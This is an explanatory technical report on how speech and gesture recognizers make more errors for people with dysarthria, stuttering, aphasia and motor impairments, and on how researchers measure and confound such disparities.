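# Bias in speech and gesture recognition against people with speech and motor impairments: measurement and mitigation

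## How speech and gesture recognizers work, and which impairments affect them

Speech recognizers turn speech into text, and gesture recognizers turn movement into commands. People use them to dictate messages, set timers, dismiss a call from a watch or control a prosthetic hand. Developers build both by training a model on recordings of people, most of whom speak and move in typical ways. The recognizers often make more errors for people whose speech or movement differs because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke, a stutter or a missing limb. In this report, a recognizer is biased against a group if it makes systematically more errors for that group than for other users, whatever its developers intended.

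### From microphone to text

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an Apple study of people who stutter, describes how a voice assistant usually processes a command. The user says a wake word such as "Hey Siri" and then the command. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), which converts speech into text, begins while the user is still talking. A separate model, called the endpointer or end-of-speech detector, usually runs alongside ASR to detect when the user has finished. A language-understanding component then identifies what the user wants, and the assistant acts on it or asks a follow-up question.

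Dictation is simpler than a voice assistant because the user typically starts and stops it with a button, so no endpointer can cut the speaker off. But a wrong word in dictation appears on the screen, while an assistant can sometimes map a garbled transcript to the right action.

An endpointer can cut a speaker off before the rest of the system has received the whole sentence. The simplest kind ends the turn after a fixed length of silence. *Next-Turn* (Tsoi, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 1,185 Chinese utterances, more than three quarters of which contained at least one pause. With a threshold of 320 milliseconds, the detector ended the turn too early in 60.0% of utterances. A threshold of 640 milliseconds reduced that to 27.0%, but the share of turns that ended promptly, within 320 milliseconds of the speaker's last sound, fell from 33.9% to 5.0%. Newer detectors also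 use cues in the speech that suggest a finished thought, and the one that Tsoi and colleagues built ended the turn too early in 5.0% of cases. They did not study speech impairments, but a fixed silence threshold limits how long any speaker can pause without being cut off.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the standard design of a speech recognizer. Every 10 milliseconds, the recognizer takes a short slice of the sound wave and measures the energy in each of about 100 frequency bands. An average word in English conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 slices. A neural network called the encoder then shortens the sequence of measurements and converts it into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the sounds in context.

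*Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 16 layers and 470 million parameters, trained on about 60,000 hours of English audio. The encoder reduces 100 slices of audio a second to 12.5 vectors a second, so an average word spans about three vectors.

The last step, decoding, turns the vectors into text. One common type of decoder writes the text piece by piece. If X is the audio and y₁, y₂, … are the pieces of text, the probability of a whole transcript is

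$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

The decoder predicts each piece of text from both the audio and the text so far, so it is partly a language model and favors word sequences that were common in its training data. This helps when one sound is unclear in an ordinary sentence, but it may cause errors when a speaker repeats words. Lea and colleagues suspect that the model gives such repetitions a low probability because they were rare in its training data.

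The other common method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), outputs one symbol per vector without a separate decoder network. Each symbol is either a letter (or longer piece of text) or a blank. CTC then merges neighboring duplicates and deletes the blanks, so "d i i n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner". The blank keeps the two n's from merging. CTC treats the symbols as independent of each other given the audio, so it doesn't learn a language model, though developers can add one. It is fast, and with a suitable encoder it can produce text while the user is still talking.

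*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public ranking that covered 86 recognizers in March 2026. The most accurate open models used decoders that write text, some of them full large language models, while CTC models were much faster but less accurate. The best system got an average of 5.42% of words wrong on short English recordings from sources such as audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, TED talks and the European Parliament. None of the test sets is dedicated to impaired speech, so the 5.42% doesn't show how well the same systems work for someone with a speech disorder.

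That percentage is a word error rate (WER), the standard measure of accuracy for speech recognizers. To compute it, one aligns the recognizer's output with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "turn the kitchen light off at nine" and the recognizer returns "turn turn the chicken light off nine". The output has one insertion (the second "turn"), one substitution ("chicken") and one deletion ("at"). Three errors in seven words give a WER of 42.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. If the user says "stop" and the output is "it's a top", the WER is 300%. The basic formula also gives every word the same weight, which is one of several reasons researchers have refined it.

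### From movement to command

A gesture recognizer likewise converts a sensor signal into a more compact description and then into an output, usually one item from a short list of commands. It can choose the wrong command, fail to choose one, or react to a movement the user didn't mean as a gesture.

A touchscreen records a gesture as a series of finger positions over time. *Understanding Gesture Input Articulation with Upper-Body Wearables* (Vatavu and Ungurean, 2022) defines a stroke as the continuous movement from when a finger lands to when it lifts. A swipe takes one stroke and the letter X takes two. Some widely used recognizers compare the drawn path with stored examples. The One Dollar recognizer, for instance, places a fixed number of evenly spaced points along the path, corrects for size and rotation, and picks the stored shape whose points lie closest on average.

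Vatavu and Ungurean point out that even a simple swipe on a smartwatch requires the wearer to bring a hand to the watch, land a finger on it, move the finger steadily in a straight and unbroken line, and lift it off. Gestures made by moving a ring or tilting the head avoid the small screen but require other abilities, such as rotating the wrist or using the neck muscles.

Camera systems usually work in two stages. *On-device Real-time Hand Gesture Recognition* (Sung, Sokal and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system in which a tracker first estimates the positions of the hand's joints in the image, a step called pose estimation. A classifier then assigns those positions to one of a set of predefined static gestures. The developer guide to Google's *Gesture Recognizer* lists the results of both stages as outputs: the joint positions, whether the hand is left or right, and the name of the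 gesture. Errors in the first stage carry over to the second, so if the tracker puts a fingertip in the wrong place, the classifier has to work with a hand shape that the user didn't make.

Wearable sensors can capture gestures without a camera. An accelerometer and a gyroscope measure how a body part moves and turns, while surface electromyography (sEMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. In *A Comparative Study of EMG- and IMU-based Gesture Recognition* (2025), researchers placed eight sensors over different muscle groups of the arm to find the best positions. Each sensor recorded both motion and muscle activity, and the researchers trained a classifier on features extracted from these signals. Because sEMG detects the muscle activity behind a movement, it also suits controlling prosthetic hands, an application that *Electromyography-Based Gesture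 Recognition* (2025) mentions.

### What the impairments change in the signal

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder. The speaker knows the right word, but weak, slow or poorly coordinated muscles distort its sounds. Dysarthria can affect breathing, the voice, resonance in the nose and mouth, the rhythm and melody of speech, and articulation (the shaping of individual sounds). Rowe, Gutz and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterizing Dysarthria Diversity for Automatic Speech Recognition* that articulation has the greatest effect on intelligibility, which is how much of the speech a human listener can understand. Clinicians often use intelligibility to grade severity, although it may not reflect changes in the voice when the impairment is mild.

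Clinicians also divide dysarthria into types. The table below follows Rowe and colleagues, with some details on Parkinson's and Huntington's disease from *Dysarthria Subgroups in Talkers with Huntington’s Disease*.

| Type | Movement problem | Example of a cause | Typical changes in the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaccid | Weakness, low muscle tone | ALS (mixed with spastic) | Weak or missing sounds that need air pressure, such as /p/ and /k/; extra /m/ and /n/ as air escapes through the nose |
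| Spastic | Stiffness | Cerebral palsy | Distorted /s/ and similar sounds |
| Ataxic | Poor coordination | Friedreich's ataxia | Confusion of /d/ with /t/; uneven loudness |
| Hypokinetic | Small, slow movements | Parkinson's disease | Quiet voice, short rushes of speech, less distinct vowels |
| Hyperkinetic | Excess movement | Huntington's disease | Variable rate and loudness; /t/ in place of /d/ |

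Many people have a mixture of types. Pitch can also change. Rowe and colleagues cite evidence that levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, improves pitch variation and voice quality.

Stuttering, a disorder of fluency, affects about 1% of people. Lea and colleagues describe its main forms as repeated sounds ("p-p-pop"), syllables or whole words, stretched sounds ("mmmmmom"), and blocks, in which speech stops with or without audible effort. An endpointer can misclassify a block as the end of a command. Repetitions add sounds that don't correspond to any additional word.

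Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, and stroke is its most familiar cause. *NUVA*, a paper on software for aphasia treatment, contrasts it with dysarthria. A person with dysarthria may aim for "spoon" and produce "poon", while a person with aphasia may pronounce every sound correctly but be unable to find the word, or say a different one. A recognizer could therefore transcribe a speaker with aphasia perfectly and still miss what that person meant. One stroke can cause both disorders. Consistent errors would be easier for a recognizer to learn, but according to Rowe and colleagues, speech with ataxic dysarthria can vary a good deal even when a speaker repeats the same phrase. *NUVA* therefore overgeneralizes when it describes the errors of dysarthria as highly consistent.

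Motor impairments affect gestures in equally varied ways:

- Tremor adds a fast wobble to a drawn path or a motion signal.
- A spasm can add a movement, or lift the finger in the middle of a stroke so that one stroke becomes two.
- Weakness and a limited range of movement make gestures smaller, or stop them before they are complete.
- Fatigue makes the last gesture of a session differ from the first.
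- With a limb difference, some of the joints that a camera tracker looks for may be absent.

A diagnosis alone gives a poor idea of how someone speaks or moves. Vatavu and Ungurean asked 14 people with upper-body motor impairments which of eleven difficulties they had, including spasm, tremor, low strength and trouble controlling direction. Of the three participants with spinal cord injuries, one injured at chest level reported two difficulties, while two injured at the same level of the neck reported eight and ten. Both participants with Parkinson's disease had tremor, but one also reported low strength, poor coordination and rapid fatigue, and the other reported none of these. The one participant with phocomelia, a condition in which limbs are short or partly absent from birth, reported only difficulty gripping. The sample is small and the difficulties are self-reported, but the results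 are enough to show that users with spinal cord injuries are not a uniform group for a recognizer.

A person's speech can also vary over time. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 40 of 61 people who stutter said their speech changes from day to day, and 34 said it changes within a day. Rowe and colleagues add that progressive diseases such as ALS can alter speech within weeks, and that medication can make it better or worse.

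Speech and motor impairments often occur together because the same diseases cause both. *Optimising Speaker-Dependent Feature Extraction Parameters to Improve Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* gives the example of Parkinson's disease, which impairs both mobility and speech, so a hands-free assistant would be especially useful to people who have it. *Estimation of Phoneme-Specific HMM Topologies for the Automatic Recognition of Dysarthric Speech* makes a similar case for people who have trouble using keyboards or the switches of an electric wheelchair. Not everyone with dysarthria has such difficulties, but for those who do, neither speech recognition nor a touchscreen is a good fallback when the other fails.

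### Training, testing and the meaning of bias

To build a recognizer for impaired speech, developers usually take a model already trained on a very large set of recordings and continue training it on a smaller, more specific set, a process called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts all or some of the model's existing parameters instead of learning them from scratch, so it can use far fewer recordings than the original training did. The smaller set might contain dysarthric speech from many people, or recordings from only the person who will use the recognizer.

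The choice of test speakers matters just as much. In a speaker-independent test, none of the test speakers contributed recordings to the training. Engert, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Time vs. Layer* when they trained models to rate features of dysarthric speech, such as imprecise consonants and harsh voice. For most features, they trained on 209 speakers and tested on 32 others. If the same speakers appear in both training and testing, a model can score well because it has learned the characteristics of their particular voices, and the score will then overstate how well it works for a new user. The equivalent for gestures is a user-independent test. A recognizer that one person has adapted to their own speech needs to be tested on new recordings from that person, which measures how well it works for them rather than for new users.

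In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) separate the engineering sense of "bias" from social bias. The engineering sense is the error that comes from simplifying a complex problem into a model. Social bias is systematic and unfair discrimination against people on grounds such as race, accent or ability. This report uses a narrower definition than social bias. It requires a systematic difference in error, which researchers can measure, and leaves open whether that difference is unfair. One failed command or one user with a high error rate does not establish bias.

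Bias in this sense can arise without ill will. Lin and colleagues distinguish three sources. Some bias predates the technology, as when training recordings favor speech that a society already regards as correct. Some comes from design choices that look neutral, and a fixed silence threshold seems a clear case. The rest appears only in use, for example when a recognizer trained on people reading aloud is used on dysarthric speech. They also point out that a system may cut a speaker off even though it would have transcribed the words correctly. Comparing error rates on complete recordings would not detect that failure.

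## Measuring the difference in error between groups of users

The simplest way to measure a disparity is to compare two error rates. Subtracting the lower rate from the higher gives a difference in percentage points, and dividing the higher by the lower gives a ratio. The two can move in opposite directions. If a new version of a recognizer cuts the share of words it gets wrong from 5% to 2% for typical speakers and from 20% to 12% for speakers with dysarthria, the difference falls from 15 to 10 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 4 to 6.

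| Version | Typical speakers | Speakers with dysarthria | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 |
| New | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 |

The new version lowers the error rate from 20% to 12% for speakers with dysarthria and from 5% to 2% for typical speakers, so the difference shrinks from 15 to 10 percentage points while the ratio grows from 4 to 6. Per 100 dictated words, a speaker with dysarthria now has 10 more errors to correct than a typical speaker, down from 15. But the new version removed 60% of the typical speakers' errors and only 40% of the errors of speakers with dysarthria. The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or correct words, while the size of the difference does not. Dividing the shares of correct words gives 80/95, or 0.84, for the old version and 88/98, or 0.90, for the new one, so by that measure the groups have moved closer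 together.

The difference between the two groups' error rates better indicates how much extra work a user has to do, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether error rates fell proportionally in both groups. Readers can calculate either one if a study reports both error rates.

Something similar to the invented example happened between 2008 and 2023. Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*, compared the best published results over that period. The lowest WER fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for other speech, so the ratio between them grew by about two thirds. The difference in points almost certainly shrank. On UA-Speech, a set of single words read by people with cerebral palsy, the best WER fell from 69.2% to 17.8%, which leaves room for a gap of at most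 17.8 points in 2023. (Those two figures actually give a factor of 3.9, which would mean that the ratio grew by about 30%.)

The comparison is also rough because the results for typical speech change from Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, to LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues note that error rates on LibriSpeech are lower partly because it is larger and far less noisy, so some of the fivefold improvement comes from an easier test. The history is decent evidence that recognition improved proportionally more for typical speakers, but the exact factors don't deserve much weight.

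With more than two groups, researchers need a way to combine the error rates. Lin and colleagues list several, including the largest gap between any two groups, the standard deviation across groups and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between all pairs of groups divided by twice the overall mean, so it is 0 when all groups have the same error rate. The table shows two of these measures for results from *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025), which tested recognizers on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), a University of Illinois collection of impaired speech. At that stage, the collection included only speakers with Parkinson's disease.

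| Recognizer | Very low severity | Low | Medium | High | Largest gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base, without fine-tuning | 10.7% | 19.6% | 39.3% | 68.4% | 57.7 points | 0.35 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on SAP | 14.7% | 21.3% | 29.8% | 51.5% | 36.8 points | 0.25 |

The fine-tuned recognizer has the smaller disparity by both measures. Its largest gap is about 21 points narrower, but 4 of those points come from worse performance for people with the mildest impairments, for whom it makes about 38% more errors than Whisper does. A recognizer that got 60% of words wrong for everybody would have no disparity. Lin and colleagues also warn that a narrow gap does not imply fairness if performance is poor for every group.

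### What a group average hides

There are two common ways to calculate a group's WER. Pooling divides the group's total errors by its total words, so people who recorded more words count for more. Averaging the speakers' individual WERs gives each speaker equal weight. If one person reads 900 words with a WER of 10% and another reads 100 words with a WER of 60%, the pooled rate is 15% and the per-speaker average is 35%.

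*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports both pooled and speaker-averaged word error rates (WER) for a competition that used SAP recordings. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, without fine-tuning, had a pooled WER of 17.1% for people with Parkinson's disease and 16.9% for people with ALS, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Averaged by speaker, the rates were 18.5% and 16.3%, a gap of 2.2 points.

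The spread within each diagnosis was much larger than either gap. The standard deviation between speakers was 19.3 points for Parkinson's disease and 10.3 points for ALS. Since a WER can't fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that a minority of speakers had very high error rates. The competition's best system roughly halved the average WER for Parkinson's disease, but the standard deviation was still 14.0 points.

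Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern with an earlier fine-tuned recognizer and 42 test speakers with Parkinson's disease. The overall WER was 23.7%. Twenty-five speakers had lower rates, 15 had higher rates of up to 50.1%, and the remaining two had rates of 67.1% and 93.1%. The overall WER doesn't show that the recognizer was useless for the speaker with the highest rate.

Intelligibility explains much more of the variation in error between speakers than diagnosis does. The scoping review *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* cites a study by Gutz and colleagues in which the recognizer got 82% of words right for speakers with normal intelligibility, 77% for mild impairment, 49% for moderate, 24% for severe and 3.9% for profound.

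These figures show how easily the choice of participants can determine a result. Suppose two studies both accurately describe their participants as "people with dysarthria", but in the first, 80% have a mild impairment and 20% a severe one, while in the second the proportions are reversed. At the rates above, the recognizer would get about 66% of words right in the first study, 16 points below its result for speakers with normal intelligibility. In the second, it would get about 35% right, a gap of 47 points.

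*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors rose with severity for all the models it examined, but most steeply for people with cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. Two people with the same severity rating but different diagnoses may therefore have quite different error rates. If there are enough speakers, it would be best to report results by severity within each diagnosis.

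Intelligibility is also hard to measure. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria* (Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues, 2026), the most objective method is to have listeners write down what they hear, then count the words they got right. Ratings are quicker but more subjective, and a listener's familiarity with the speaker or with dysarthria can affect the results of both methods. Speakers grouped as "moderate" in one study may therefore be grouped as "severe" in another.

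Ratings can also cluster at one end of the scale. Speech-language pathologists rated 5,342 of the early SAP recordings from people with Parkinson's disease on scales from 1 (within normal limits) to 7. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues report that 76% of the recordings received a 1 for intelligibility, but only 320 (6%) received a 1 for naturalness. Sorting these recordings by intelligibility would put most of them in one group, even though nearly all of them sound impaired to a clinician. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (Jia, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast between intelligibility and naturalness ratings in a later release with five diagnoses.

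Human listeners are another baseline for a recognizer. Choi and colleagues had 168 adults and five recognizers transcribe the speech of 20 children with dysarthria. The accuracy of four of the recognizers correlated strongly with that of the listeners, so those recognizers and the listeners tended to make more errors on the same children. They weren't necessarily equally accurate, because the correlation would be perfect even if a recognizer's accuracy were 30 percentage points below the listeners' for every child.

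### A regression with a term for each speaker

Researchers also need to know whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance. A common method treats every recording as independent, but 300 recordings from one person are much less informative than one recording from each of 300 people. If the one person's speech or gestures are hard to recognize, all 300 of their recordings will tend to have more errors.

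Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression to deal with this. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of word errors in recording $j$ of speaker $i$, and $N_{ij}$ the number of words in the correct transcript. The model is

$$C_{ij}\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}),\qquad \log\lambda_{ij}=\log N_{ij}+\mu_{f(i)}+\theta^{\top}x_{ij}+r_i,\qquad r_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

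Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of errors. The term $\log N_{ij}$ accounts for the length of the recording, so the rest of the equation describes errors per word. $\mu_{f(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group. $x_{ij}$ contains other properties of the speaker or sentence, such as age, and $\theta$ measures their effects. The random term $r_i$ raises or lowers the error rate for all of one speaker's recordings. The model estimates how much speakers vary ($\sigma$) and includes this variation in the uncertainty of the group effect.

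The result is a ratio. If $\mu$ is 1.1 higher for people with dysarthria than for typical speakers, their error rate is about 3 times as high ($e^{1.1}$), other things being equal.

Liu and colleagues tested the regression on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate. Each group had 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings, and the speakers varied with $\sigma = 0.4$. The usual method wrongly found a significant difference in 42.6% of the simulations, while the regression did so in 5.2%, close to the expected 5%.

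In another simulation, a nuisance factor raised the error rate by about 11%. It affected 90% of the recordings in one group and 10% in the other. The usual method found a false difference between the groups 83.3% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a regression that included the factor.

They then compared men and women in LibriSpeech. By the usual method, men had a significantly lower WER in one part of the test data (a ratio of 0.86) and a significantly higher one in the other (1.34). With the regression, the ratios changed little, to 0.88 and 1.28, but the 95% confidence intervals widened to 0.67–1.14 and 0.93–1.76, so neither difference was significant. With only 40 speakers in one part and 33 in the other, these data are not enough to tell whether men and women have equal or different error rates.

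*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the Fair-Speech dataset, used the same kind of regression, with demographic group as the fixed effect and speaker as the random effect. In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, Liu (2026) kept the Poisson distribution for insertions, which have no upper limit, but used a binomial distribution for deletions and substitutions, which can't exceed the number of words spoken. Liu also added a numerical summary of each sentence's content to the model, in case one group read harder sentences. In one part of LibriSpeech, the male-to-female error ratio fell from 1.16 without controls to 1.13 with the speaker term and 1.02 with sentence content as well.

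None of these experiments compared impaired with typical speech. The model assumes that speakers vary by the same amount within each group, but speakers with impairments may vary much more than typical speakers. This matters because a few people with very high error rates raise a group's mean more than its median. If $\sigma$ were 0.4 for typical speakers and 1.0 for speakers with dysarthria, the ratio of the mean error rates would be about 1.5 times the ratio of the medians. Fitting a separate $\sigma$ for each group would solve this.

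The other problem is choosing which variables to include in $x_{ij}$. Controlling for age makes sense when the impaired group is older. But if dysarthria caused the slow speech, controlling for slow speech would remove part of the effect the regression is supposed to measure.

### How the 2025 challenge scored a transcript

The definition of an error can also change the size of a disparity. The SAP challenge modified the basic WER in two ways. For recording $i$, Zheng and colleagues calculated

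$$\text{WER}_i=\min\left(1,\ \min_{j\in\{0,1\}}\frac{S_{i,j}+D_{i,j}+I_{i,j}}{N_{i,j}}\right)$$

where $S$, $D$, $I$ and $N$ are the same counts as in the basic formula. They then averaged over all recordings, giving longer ones more weight.

The index $j$ ranges over two correct transcripts of each recording, one with repetitions, false starts and other disfluencies, and one without them. The score uses whichever gives the lower WER. If a person says "play play my my music", a recognizer that returns "play my music" has a WER of 40% against the full transcript, since two of five words are missing, but it scores 0% because it matches the transcript without disfluencies. A recognizer that returns all five words also scores 0%.

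This is reasonable for a competition, because some applications need every sound and others only the intended message. It is less informative for a particular user. Someone who dictates an email and gets every repetition on the screen has to delete them, even though the recognizer gets a perfect score. The choice of transcript made no difference for 84.7% of the baseline recognizer's outputs. Another 11.9% matched the clean version better, and 3.5% matched the full one better.

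The other modification caps each recording's WER at 100%, however many extra words the recognizer adds. Zheng and colleagues introduced the cap so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate the result. There is a good case for it, because Phukon and colleagues show a transcript full of repeated sounds that has a WER of 256%, although a reader can still understand it.

But the cap also hides some of the worst failures. Suppose a user gives ten commands of four words each. The recognizer gets nine right, but on the tenth it falls into a loop and produces 44 wrong words. Without the cap, the WER is 44 errors in 40 words, or 110%. With the cap it is 10%, the same as if the recognizer had returned nothing for the tenth command. Neither number is a good measure of this failure. When the recognizer returns nothing, the user can easily notice and repeat the command, but a screen of invented text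 takes time to delete and might trigger the wrong action.

In an example from Phukon and colleagues, someone said "open Duolingo" and the recognizer got the second word wrong, for a WER of 50%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to correct the transcript, it added five more wrong words and raised the WER to 300%. Under the challenge's rule, the WER would have risen only to 100%.

Moure and colleagues used the same cap in their tests. One model, Audio Flamingo 3, had a WER of 49.5% when given no written instruction, because it produced descriptions of the audio and commentary instead of transcripts. The capped WER does not distinguish this from ordinary misrecognition. If such failures are more common for one group, the cap will also make the disparity look smaller. Reporting the share of recordings that reached the cap, along with the number of inserted words, would restore most of the information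 lost to the cap.

The challenge also used a semantic score to measure how much of the meaning survived. It is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$\text{SemScore}=0.40\,S_{\text{NLI}}+0.28\,S_{\text{BERT}}+0.32\,S_{\text{Soundex}}$$

$S_{\text{NLI}}$ uses a natural language inference model to estimate whether the recognizer's output and the correct transcript imply each other. $S_{\text{BERT}}$ compares the meanings of their words in context, and $S_{\text{Soundex}}$ compares how they would sound. Comparing word meanings isn't enough, because "the project deadline is flexible" and "the project deadline is not flexible" have a BERT-based similarity of 0.87.

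Phukon and colleagues had six people rate 100 pairs of transcripts from 1 to 5 for how understandable they were and how much meaning they kept, then fitted the weights to the average ratings. On held-out pairs, the combined score correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than WER or any of the three parts alone. This is a good result, but 100 pairs is a small sample for a general measure of meaning.

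WER and the semantic score can disagree about a single sentence. Zheng and colleagues give two outputs for the question "how do you spell exercise":

| Output | WER | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| "how do you feel exercise" | 20% | 41.8% |
| "how to spell exercise" | 40% | 90.4% |

The first output has only one wrong word, but it is the key word. The second has two errors, but an assistant could still answer the question. However, the two measures had a correlation of −0.96 across the 29 systems that Zheng and colleagues analyzed, so they rank systems in nearly the same order.

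WER and semantic score are still not interchangeable for comparing groups of people. In the same challenge, the baseline recognizer had practically the same pooled WER for speakers with Parkinson's disease and ALS, but its semantic score was about four points higher for Parkinson's disease (78.0% versus 74.1%).

### Confounding: when something else differs between the groups

Even a good measure can be misleading if the groups differ in ways other than the impairment. Many published comparisons rely on UA-Speech and on TORGO, a set of words and sentences recorded by eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS and seven typical speakers. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) divided the eight dysarthric speakers into two with mild dysarthria, two with moderate and four with severe. One person with an unusual voice would therefore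 make up half of the mild or moderate group.

SAP is much larger, but its smaller groups have had the same problem. Zheng and colleagues could compare only Parkinson's disease and ALS, because the final test set had too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that the second challenge's hidden test sets together have 66 speakers with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 with stroke and 13 with Parkinson's disease. These numbers make comparisons between diagnoses far more feasible. However, the average WERs of the two challenges aren't comparable, because people with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the test speech in the first and are 7% of the test speakers in the second.

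Typical speakers who serve as controls should resemble the impaired group in other respects. *SpeechDx* (2026) describes TORGO's controls as matched for age and gender and UA-Speech's as matched for age. Choi and colleagues cite accuracies of about 99% for typical adults and 91% for typical children, so comparing children with dysarthria to typical adults would count errors due to age as errors due to dysarthria.

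SAP recruits only people with impairments, so a comparison group of typical speakers has to come from another source. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues report that a recognizer had a WER of 3.4% for typical speakers and 36.3% for people with Parkinson's disease. The second rate is almost 11 times the first, but the difference may also reflect differences in age, sentences and microphones. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition* tested only TORGO's speakers with dysarthria, so it can compare error across levels of severity but can't measure the gap between dysarthric and typical speech.

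Another problem arises when the test sentences also occur in the training data. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned a recognizer on SAP and tested it on new speakers, but people in the training data had also read some of the test sentences.

| Recognizer | Sentences also in training | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 960 hours of audiobooks | 45.4% | 36.3% |
| Fine-tuned on SAP | 5.2% | 23.7% |

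Fine-tuning appears to remove 89% of the errors when the test sentences also occur in the training data, but it removes 35% when the sentences are new. The first figure is inflated because the recognizer had learned those sentences in training. The speakers were new in both cases, so a speaker-independent test is not enough to prevent this inflation. The 2025 challenge therefore scored only new sentences.

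Older datasets make the separation difficult. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes how UA-Speech is usually divided into three blocks, two for training and one for testing. All three contain the same 155 common words, and each adds 100 uncommon words. The same people with dysarthria also appear in both training and testing. Results on this test, including the fall to 17.8%, are therefore a poor guide to how well a recognizer would handle new people and unrestricted speech.

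*Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that all TORGO speakers had the same prompts, so leaving one speaker out of the training data still leaves in that speaker's sentences, spoken by others. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) instead divided TORGO's 482 prompts, using 385 for training and 97 for testing. This keeps the test sentences out of the training data but makes the test smaller.

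Recording conditions can also differ between groups. *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the speech with that of the background noise and is negative when the noise is stronger. In UA-Speech, the ratio averaged 3.7 decibels for typical speakers and −7.6 for speakers with dysarthria. In TORGO, it averaged 2.1 and −4.0.

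Quiet voices could account for some of this, so Schu and colleagues took the parts of each recording without speech and trained classifiers to tell from them whether the speaker had dysarthria. On UA-Speech, one classifier was right for 100% of speakers using the non-speech parts and 81% using the speech. On TORGO, another was right for 100% and 71%, respectively. The researchers located the speech with an automatic aligner, which may be less accurate for dysarthric speakers and may have left some speech or breathing in the non-speech parts. Still, the most likely explanation is that the background differs between the groups.

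Schu and colleagues studied classifiers that detect dysarthria and did not measure how the noise affects speech recognition. But noise makes recognition harder, so some of the gap between typical and dysarthric speakers in these two datasets probably comes from the recordings. Comparing speakers with dysarthria only to one another avoids the difference in noise between the groups, though noise may vary among those speakers as well.

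### Who and what gets left out

Excluding people can also change a study's result. By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's disease had registered with SAP, which did not accept 463 of them because speech-language pathologists judged their speech to be within normal limits. That makes sense for a project that collects impaired speech, but the resulting WER doesn't apply to people with Parkinson's disease in general. If the 463 had the typical WER of 3.4% and the rest had 36.3%, the average for all 746 would be about 16%.

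Other exclusions make results look better than they should. SAP's staff also checked whether people had a good internet connection and could manage the recording process, with a helper if necessary. Everyone with Parkinson's disease in the first release could read the prompts from a screen. People with the most severe impairments are probably the least likely to pass such checks. Researchers can narrow the sample further when they choose which recordings to use. Moure and colleagues needed recordings with clinicians' ratings, which excluded all the speakers with stroke. *Training Data Augmentation* removed TORGO recordings that had no transcript or were too short to contain speech. Some of this is unavoidable, since calculating a WER requires a correct transcript. But if the missing transcripts are mainly for speech that the transcribers couldn't understand, the results leave out the hardest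 cases.

The same applies to gestures. Suppose a person attempts 100 gestures, and the camera system fails to find the hand in 30 of them and identifies 63 of the remaining 70 correctly. A study that drops the 30 failures reports an accuracy of 90%, although the person got the right command in only 63% of attempts. If the system almost never loses track of typical users' hands, dropping those trials hides most of the disparity. The number of people and trials excluded from each group, and the reasons for excluding them, are therefore as important as the error rate. When each gesture is scored as correct or incorrect, a binomial regression with a random term for each user can replace the Poisson model used for word errors.

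## Why recognizers make more errors on dysarthric speech

Recognizers learn which sounds go with which words almost entirely from typical speech. Dysarthria distorts some sounds, removes others, makes different sounds alike, and changes how long sounds last. The resulting errors depend on the recognizer's design and, above all, on how severe the dysarthria is.

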